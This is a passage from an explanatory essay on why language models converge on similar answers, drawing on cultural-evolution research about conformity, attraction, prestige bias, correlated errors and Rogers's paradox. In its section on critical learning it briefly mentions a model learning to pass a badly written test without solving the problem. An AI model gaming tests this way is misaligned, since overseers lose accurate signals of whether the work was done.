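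Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence that reward models, which stand in for human judges during training, can give different scores to answers that people like equally. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with the reward models' scores. The models agreed less with people when people rated the answers as similar in quality. This makes it plausible that the choice among equally liked answers is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that reward models score common answers higher.

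Preference tuning adds surprisingly little similarity in the open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage. Fortier and colleagues ran Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests on OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models of several sizes. Most similarity scores were already above 0.7 after supervised fine-tuning, and preference tuning raised them only modestly. Parikh found the same order of events with single words. These are the percentages of answers that matched the census's most common one:

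| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23 | 54 | 58 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25 | 37 | 43 | 42 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5 | 22 | 19 | 18 |

The first step is large partly because base models are still learning to answer questions. Parikh cites a 2026 study by Mingyi Liu that gives preference tuning a bigger role. It used a different measure and traced the loss of variety within a model to that stage. Commercial developers may also tune their models much more heavily than the makers of OLMo and Tülu do.

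Supervised fine-tuning can pass on the effects of preference tuning, because developers often take the example answers from models that have already had it. The word "serendipity" may be an example. The OLMo 3.1 base model never chose it in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning it did so 14 percent of the time. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but some of those show a random-word tool whose output a model had made up, and the tool returned "serendipity" most often. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning then reduced the model's use of the word to 2 percent.

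This looks like copying from machine text, though Parikh calls it only a correlation. It doesn't yet point to conformity. Showing conformity would require knowing what share of the tool's words were "serendipity" and finding that the model chose the word at a higher rate.

### Attraction in chains of copiers

Attraction is easiest to see in a transmission chain, the laboratory version of the telephone game. One participant rewrites a text, the next rewrites that version without seeing the original, and so on. Each participant sees only one version, so there is no majority to copy. If texts in such chains change in a consistent direction, conformity can't be the reason.

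Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, had ChatGPT summarise a story, then summarise its own summary, and so on, using material from five earlier experiments on people. The model tended to keep the same kinds of information as people, including gossip, threats, bad news and details that fit gender stereotypes. In one story, a man was "taking" an old woman's bag, which could mean helping her or robbing her, and the summaries mostly turned such ambiguous details into something bad. Most of the change happened in the first summary. These chains show what the model tends to keep, but not whether different starting texts would become more alike.

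Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tested convergence with 20 starting texts and chains of 50 steps. Six models rephrased the texts, took inspiration from them or continued them. For each property, such as length or toxicity, the researchers fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value

Differences between the starting texts survive in full when s is 1 and vanish when s is 0. The strength of attraction is 1 − s, and the texts move towards I/(1 − s). If I is 600 characters and s is 0.25, a text of 2,000 characters would shrink to 1,100 and one of 400 would grow to 700. Further chains would bring both closer to 800.

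Perez and colleagues found some attraction for every model, task and property. It was strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had the strongest attractor of the properties, at a value close to zero. Raising the temperature of one model strengthened attraction in the more constrained tasks. Conformity that comes from sampling would instead weaken, because a higher temperature lowers the conformity exponent.

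However, GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model made texts shorter on average, while Mixtral and GPT-4o mini made them longer. Attraction can therefore make one model's texts more alike while making different models' texts less alike. It explains similarity between models only if they have the same attractors, which would have to come from shared data, ancestry or tuning. Perez and colleagues also measured only general properties such as length and mood, and texts that match on these can be about different things.

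Even a tiny preference for one word can make it the more common one after many rounds of copying. Suppose that a model copying assistant replies changes "Sure" to "Certainly" 1 percent of the time and makes the opposite change 3 percent of the time. A single copy would look accurate, but in the long run "Sure" would appear in 3/(1 + 3), or 75 percent, of the replies, whichever word came first. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) explains such effects with iterated learning, a Bayesian theory of how subtle biases grow as culture passes from learner to learner. Experiments with several language models supported the theory's predictions.

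Fortier and colleagues' result is another example of attraction. The only metaphor about time in the fine-tuning data compared it to a sandwich, but the model still tended to compare time to a river.

### The dispute over S-shaped curves

Nobody can rerun the history of AI with different majorities, so researchers might instead look for conformity in records of what models adopted. Biologists have debated a similar method, which treats S-shaped adoption curves in animals as evidence of conformity.

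The simulations in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* produced S-shaped curves without conformist copying. Each group had 100 members, who started with one of two variants at random. Under one rule, everyone copied at random from the same five demonstrators. Through drift, these five soon all have the same variant, so everyone may be adopting variant A while only 70 percent of the whole group has it. Under another rule, everyone preferred the same variant and often declined to copy the other. In both cases, an S-shaped curve fitted the pooled results of 1,000 runs better than a straight line.

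Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018), in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, showed that the preference result depended on how the runs began. All of them started near an even split, and the preferred variant then grew. Shares of A below one half therefore came almost entirely from runs in which the group preferred B, and shares above one half from runs in which it preferred A. The apparent S was two straight lines with different slopes, joined in the middle, and it disappeared when they started the runs from many different shares. They accepted the result with five demonstrators, but argued that it requires a small group with very few leaders, whom a researcher would probably notice.

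Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018), in *Reply to ‘Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission’*, answered that real studies also pool groups with different preferences, and that small groups with a few leaders are not unusual. They also argued that random copying could have produced the S-shaped curve in a well-known study of great tits, because that study covered more than 2,000 observations. They withdrew this argument in *Author Correction* (2019) because the limit of about 2,000 applied to the observations each bird had made, which averaged six. They kept their broader advice to use population patterns to rule out explanations rather than to prove one.

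That advice applies well to AI. Having only a handful of demonstrators may be unusual among birds but is normal in distillation, where five popular teachers could produce an S-shaped curve among hundreds of student models. Pooling many questions could also recreate the two joined lines. The common answers in such data would mostly be ones that models tend to give even without copying, and the rare answers would mostly be ones they tend not to give.

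A stronger method is to simulate each explanation and see which fits the data best. Lachlan, Ratmann and Nowicki (2018) did this with the songs of 615 swamp sparrows in *Cultural conformity generates extremely stable traditions in bird song*. According to *Collective posterior inference from highly variable empirical replicates*, the birds came from six separate populations, and the model allowed for copying errors, attractive syllables, unequal influence among tutors and conformity. The best estimates were a copying error rate of 1.85 percent and a conformist bias. Denton and colleagues report that conformity fitted the distribution of syllables better than a preference for certain syllables or tutors did.

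Researchers could fit similar models to the answers of AI systems, but they would have less independent data. Lachlan and colleagues studied six sparrow populations with partly independent histories. AI companies train on the same web and often on each other's output, so the industry is closer to a single population with one history.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

An experiment can create the separate histories that the industry lacks. Fortier and colleagues partly did this by starting from one base model and varying the metaphors in its fine-tuning data. But each topic had only one added metaphor, so no majority competed with a minority, and the model had no information about who had written it.

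A fuller version would again fine-tune copies of one base model, which holds ancestry and earlier training constant. The training data would contain questions about imaginary objects, each with two invented names, A and B. The researchers would randomly set A's share of the examples for each question. Each example would also name the model that supposedly wrote it. In half of the questions, A would be credited to a famous model and B to an unknown one, and in the other half the credits would be reversed. Since only the model names change, differences in writing style or quality can't influence the result.

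The researchers would then ask each question without naming any model and record p', the probability that the student answers A. The measurements could be fitted with

ln(p'/(1 − p')) = a ln(p/(1 − p)) + h ± t

where p is A's share of the examples. The conformity exponent a measures the response to the majority, and h measures attraction to A. The term t measures prestige bias, with a plus sign if the famous name accompanied A and a minus sign if it accompanied B. The table shows what each bias would do on its own, with a at 1.25 or with h or t at 0.3:

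| A's share of the examples | Unbiased copying | Conformity | Attraction to A | Famous name on A | Famous name on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 15% | 25% | 25% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 57% | 57% | 43% |
| 80% | 80% | 85% | 84% | 84% | 75% |

These biases are hard to tell apart by studying only common answers, since three of them turn 80 percent into 84 or 85 percent. Conformity and attraction can be distinguished when answer A is rare, because conformity then makes it rarer while attraction makes it more common. Swapping the names distinguishes attraction from prestige.

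Testing the remaining causes would require further comparisons that replace the invented names with familiar answers such as "oak", because models have no shared history with invented names. If two base models trained separately on the same text have the same h for "oak", the text is the likely source, but if only models with a common ancestor have the same h, the likely source is their ancestry. Repeating the measurements after preference tuning would show whether that stage changes a, h or both.

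Researchers can use the names in the training examples to test whether the student model has a prestige bias, but in practice developers choose the teacher. Researchers could test developers separately by offering them the same two datasets with the teachers' names swapped and seeing whether their choice follows the data or the name.

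## When copying the majority or the leader helps, and what keeps variety

If models favour common answers, or developers favour famous teachers, the preference might be sensible. Theorists of cultural evolution explain both biases as shortcuts that usually help the copier. According to *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?*, following a majority works very well if each individual is right more often than not and decides independently. The world must also change slowly, or the majority's knowledge will be out of date. Copying prestigious people works if attention goes to those who are good at what the learner wants to learn.

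### Three sources, each right 70 percent of the time

Suppose a learner asks three sources a yes-or-no question, and each source is right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. This is the three-demonstrator model with D = 1, where the right answer is a variant with a 70 percent share. If the three sources always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time, and the learner gains nothing by asking more than one.

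The general result is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If enough independent voters are each right more than half the time, the majority is almost certain to be right. A narrow majority is less reliable. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of fourteen independent advisers, each right 70 percent of the time. Their majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall, but only 84.5 percent of the time when they split eight to six. Opposing votes cancel out, so an eight-to-six split provides only as much evidence as two advisers who agree.

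If each source is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2 percent of the time, so voting lowers accuracy. This can happen on some questions even when average accuracy is 70 percent. Suppose models are right 90 percent of the time on six questions in ten and 40 percent on the other four. Their average is 70 percent, but a majority of three is right only 72.4 percent of the time. A majority of thousands is right 60 percent of the time, because it gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves this limit in general. It also explains why more votes couldn't help the model whose majority answers to AIME25 were nearly all wrong.

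### How independent the errors of different models are

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as right if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it. The models were right 67.5 percent of the time on average, and their majority was right 72.0 percent of the time. In a simulation with the same error rates but independent errors, the majority was right about 94 percent of the time. Copying the majority instead of a random model would therefore raise accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, compared with about 26 if the models' errors were independent.

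The effective number of independent votes summarises this loss. For k voters whose errors have an average correlation φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The correlation among the nine models was 0.39, so their votes counted as about 2.2 independent ones. A learner that copied equal amounts of text from all nine would have nine effective demonstrators but little more than two independent opinions. Adding voters can't raise the number of independent votes above 1/φ, where φ is the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.1 a thousand voters count as only about ten independent ones.

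Kohli chose many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the models' "errors" were reasonable readings. But even on sentences where at least 80 percent of annotators agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes, and to 2.0 when choosing the better of two chatbot replies in a separate test. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 percent of the time.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On average, 87 percent of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. For 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right, but that figure overstates the group's ability, because one of 15 models will often pick the right option by luck. A learner can follow the best model only after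 identifying it, which requires checking some answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that when two models both missed a question on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33 percent, but that baseline is too low because some wrong options are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this by measuring how often the remaining models chose the same wrong option. Many pairs of models still shared more errors than chance would explain.

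Even a single model can produce partly independent errors if a developer uses it in different ways. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers identified which speakers at city council meetings were members of the public. All three ran on the same model but received different inputs, and their majority vote was right 87.7 percent of the time, more often than any of the three alone.

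### When the majority is out of date

*Conformity and Group Performance* (Abofol, Erev and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2023) tested how conformity affects groups when the better option changes. Groups of three students chose between two buttons 100 times, and each group's majority decided which button counted. One button gave better rewards for the first 60 rounds, and the other did afterwards. In half of the groups, a student who disagreed with the majority lost two points and each member of the majority gained one.

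Before the change, groups whose members were paid to agree chose the better button 79 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the other groups, a difference that could be due to chance. After the change, they chose the better button 37 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the other groups. Just after the change, a student who disagreed with the other two was right more than 60 percent of the time. The experiment shows how conformity affects a group, but not how much people conform without an incentive, because the penalty for dissent made the students conform.

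A language model has the same problem when a fact changes after most of the text about it was written. If a software library renames a command, thousands of old pages still give the old name and only a few give the new one. A model that exaggerates the majority pattern in its training text will give the old name even more often than the web does.

One response is to prefer recent sources. In the simulations in *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, learners evolved a strong preference for copying the young when the environment changed often, but not so often that most of them stopped copying. The drawback for developers is that newer web pages contain much more machine-generated text.

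### What rank and popularity reveal about a teacher

A high benchmark rank is good evidence that a model can solve problems like those in the benchmark. It is weaker evidence that the model is a good teacher. Models trained on QwQ-32B's outputs outperformed those trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which had scored higher than QwQ-32B. A high rank gives hardly any information about unrelated traits. For example, NVIDIA could not have learned from a mathematics score that some of its teacher models occasionally produced nationalistic reasoning.

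More accurate models also make more similar mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' data, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. By their regression, the rate is about 74 percent for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Having the same developer adds only about 2 percentage points. Some of this agreement may come from faults in the answer key, since good models would agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong. Even so, a developer who picks the top few models on a leaderboard probably gets less variety than their number suggests. In Kohli's data, the best models from each of the seven families together amounted to 1.9 independent votes, compared with 2.1 for seven models with the average correlation.

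Rankings are even less reliable when one model grades the others. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. It also underrates models more accurate than itself.

Popularity is probably a poorer guide to skill than rank is, because it also depends on price, licence and convenience. Once developers choose a teacher because others have, its popularity can keep growing without new evidence of merit. In the runaway case, the standard of merit also drifts away from skill.

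### Rogers's paradox

Copying can benefit each copier without benefiting the population. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed this with an imaginary species, the snerdwump. Some snerdwumps investigate their surroundings, which takes effort but always leads them to the right behaviour. The others copy a random member of the previous generation. Occasionally the environment changes and old knowledge becomes useless.

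Let q be the share of copiers and u the chance of a change in each generation. Every copied behaviour goes back, through a chain of copiers, to a snerdwump that investigated. The chance that this happened τ generations ago is q^(τ−1)(1 − q), and the chance that nothing has changed since is (1 − u)^τ. Adding up all the possible lengths gives the chance that a copier's knowledge is still current:

(1 − q)(1 − u) / (1 − q(1 − u))

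Suppose current knowledge is worth 1, investigating subtracts 0.4, copying subtracts nothing, and u is 0.1. Investigators earn 0.6 whatever the others do. The first copier earns 0.9, so copying spreads. As it spreads, fewer snerdwumps investigate and the copied knowledge gets older. When five in six snerdwumps are copiers, copiers also earn 0.6, and copying stops spreading. The population's average is then 0.6, the same as if nobody copied.

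The paradox disappears if the environment never changes. In the tutorial simulation *Model 18*, copiers then take over almost completely and average fitness rises. The problem is therefore more serious for changing subjects such as software and current affairs than for arithmetic. Choosing better demonstrators is not enough to solve it. Jędrzejewski and Hernández note that average fitness still didn't rise when learners preferred to copy the fittest individuals, or copied only those who had investigated for themselves.

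Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical Social Learning*, proposed a solution that works. Critical learners copy first, then learn for themselves if the copied behaviour turns out badly. With the numbers above, suppose that everyone does this and that testing a copied behaviour lowers the payoff by t. The behaviour fails in one generation out of ten, and investigating then lowers everyone's payoff by 0.4. The average payoff is 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 − t, or 0.96 − t, which is better than 0.6 as long as t is less than 0.36.

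Critical learning depends on tests that take less work than finding the answer from scratch. Code and formal proofs have such tests, because a program can run the code or check each step of the proof. Developers use these programs, called verifiers, to decide which answers to reward in training. Unlike a reward for matching the majority, a verifier's reward reinforces the right answer even when the model usually gives a wrong one.

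Guha and colleagues found that filtering out wrong answers hardly helped, but their filters relied on another model's judgement or on agreement with the majority, so they checked copies against other copies. A verifier can also have gaps, and a model may learn to pass a badly written test without solving the problem. Most essays, jokes and political opinions have no verifier.

### What uniformity is good for

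Some choices are valuable only because others make them too. Two AI agents that write dates in different orders will misunderstand each other, and it matters little which order they settle on. Molleman, Pen and Weissing (2013), in *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour*, call such situations coordination games. In their simulations, conformity made groups settle on one behaviour faster. It also made them more likely to settle on the behaviour that was more common at the start, even if the other would have been better for everyone.

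Because conformity works against rare variants, it removes mistakes such as misprints, but it also keeps good new variants from spreading. *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning* found that conformity evolved in most of its simulations because it screens out rare bad behaviour. But when two groups needed different behaviours, conformity did not help members of the smaller group, because they mostly observed individuals from the larger one. Speakers of a minority dialect could have the same problem with an assistant that gives the most common usage.

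Copying a leader can spread a real improvement quickly. For example, OpenThinker3-7B learned mathematics from QwQ-32B's solutions. A developer who avoided distillation to preserve variety would have missed a gain like this.

The right amount of uniformity depends on whether people value their differences. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models writers who can move towards the style of a shared AI model. Each writer considers three things: the clarity gained by conforming (weight b), the loss of a preferred style (weight c) and the value of being distinguishable from others (weight θ). If θ is zero, conforming is useful standardisation. Otherwise writers conform too much, because they ignore how their own distinctive style makes other writers more distinctive too. When b is 3 and c and θ are both 1, each writer moves two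 thirds of the way to the shared style, although moving halfway would be best for the group.

### What uniformity costs

Conformity is harmful when people do better by choosing differently from one another. If every navigation assistant recommends the same side street, the street jams. Molleman and colleagues found that in such cases learning from results preserves a mixture of behaviours, while strong conformity lets one behaviour take over.

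When models share errors, an applicant misjudged by one employer's model is also less likely to get a second chance from another employer. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who used language models to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview when each employer used a randomly chosen model, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if employers chose applicants at random. Not all of these exclusions were mistakes, because the employers had the same job description and accurate judges would also reject many of the same people. The harm is to good applicants whom the models misjudge in the same way.

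Some variants are also more likely to disappear than others. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), a review of research on language, perspective and reasoning, argues that model output drifts towards the norms of wealthy, English-speaking populations. In one study it cites, model-written college essays resembled those of affluent applicants and varied less within each group. Less varied writing also makes it harder to infer anything about the author.

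### Several unrelated teachers

Developers can restore lost variants with human text, and they can also change how the copying works, most simply by using several teachers. The teachers' brands are a poor guide to how different they are. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and the closest pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

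Tieman and Markou tested whether models that write alike also make the same mistakes. They compared 38 models' answers to open-ended requests by compressing them, since two texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together. After adjusting for how often each character occurs, they compared the distances between models' answers with the models' mistakes on ten separate benchmarks. Excess shared error, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference. The overall correlation between distance and shared error was weak, at about −0.2. The study also covers only finished models, so it doesn't show what a student model would learn from a mixture of dissimilar teachers.

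Adding a second teacher lowers the student's quality if that teacher is worse than the first. Guha and colleagues' comparison of three teachers allows a rough estimate of the loss. If mixing teachers simply averaged their students' scores, replacing half of QwQ-32B's examples with DeepSeek-R1's would lower the score by 1.3 points, and using Phi-4-reasoning-plus's instead would lower it by 6.8. Variety therefore lowers quality only slightly when the alternatives are nearly as good as the leader.

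### Partly separated lineages

Another option is to let groups develop separately and exchange results only occasionally. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd tested this on people in 2016 with a computer task in which solutions build on earlier ones. In fully connected groups, learning from successful members sharply reduced variety. Partly connected groups of the same size kept more variety and reached complex solutions that the fully connected groups never found.

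In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) simulated people who learn a skill from the most skilled person around them. Most learners fall short of that person by about α. The parameter β sets how widely results vary, and a few lucky learners do better than their teacher. Some people use AI as an aid, which reduces α by 20 percent and β by 5 percent. Others let AI do the work for them, which halves both.

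The scatter matters because the next generation learns from the best result. With N learners, the best result in each generation exceeds the previous best by an average of

β(ln N + 0.577) − α

Halving both α and β halves the pace of progress. Groups that relied on AI to do the work led at first because their typical member made smaller errors, but groups that used AI as an aid overtook them after 18 generations.

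In Zhong and colleagues' simulation, people who let AI do the work still took over when everyone could learn from everyone, because they did better than their neighbours in the short run. Dividing the population into groups could reverse this. In one example, using AI as an aid spread through all three groups when 85 percent of contacts stayed within a group. With other settings, it spread reliably only above about 90 percent. Zhong and colleagues conclude that developers should train several specialised models on more varied data. Their simulation supports this only by analogy, because it includes people who use AI but no competing lines of models.

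In the meantime, separation delays each lineage's access to the others' improvements. It is also hard to maintain, because AI companies train on a common web. In the earlier two-group calculation, exchange above one learner in eight erased the difference between the groups.

### Selecting rare examples

A developer can also make the data anticonformist by giving rare variants more weight than their share. In *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable*, simulated agents prefer to listen to original opinions and benefit from having listeners. This keeps opinions varied, which keeps the crowd useful to consult. Simulated learners in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* often came to prefer the minority's choice when the environment changed very quickly.

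Many rare answers are rare because they are wrong, so giving rare answers more weight also increases errors. If 3 percent of answers contain an error and a developer reweights the data with a conformity exponent of 0.8, the erroneous share rises to 5.8 percent. A verifier can remove the errors first, so that the extra weight goes only to unusual answers that work. Without a verifier, reweighting is safest for names, metaphors and other choices that have no wrong answer. Benati and colleagues' remedy of training on high-temperature samples carries a similar risk, because it also favours rare variants whether or not they are right.

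### Personalised models

Thejaswi and colleagues compared a shared model with personalised ones. In their equations, each writer's style settles between a preferred style and the model's, and λ is the weight on the model. The developer keeps retraining the models on what the writers produce. If every writer uses the same model, the difference between two writers shrinks to 1 − λ of the difference between their preferred styles. If a share ρ of each model's new training text comes from its own user and the rest from everyone, the remaining fraction is

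(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

When λ is 0.8, a shared model leaves 20 percent of the original difference between writers. Personalised models leave 33 percent when ρ is 0.5 and all of it when ρ is 1. In a simulation of 100 writers, the average difference between their styles tripled, from 0.057 to 0.171, as ρ rose from 0 to 1. These results come from equations and simulated writers, and nobody yet knows what values of λ or ρ would describe real writers.

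The equations for personalised models don't include quality, but personalisation would probably reduce it. A model trained only on its user's writing can't pass on a clearer phrase from someone else, and it will learn the user's mistakes along with their style.
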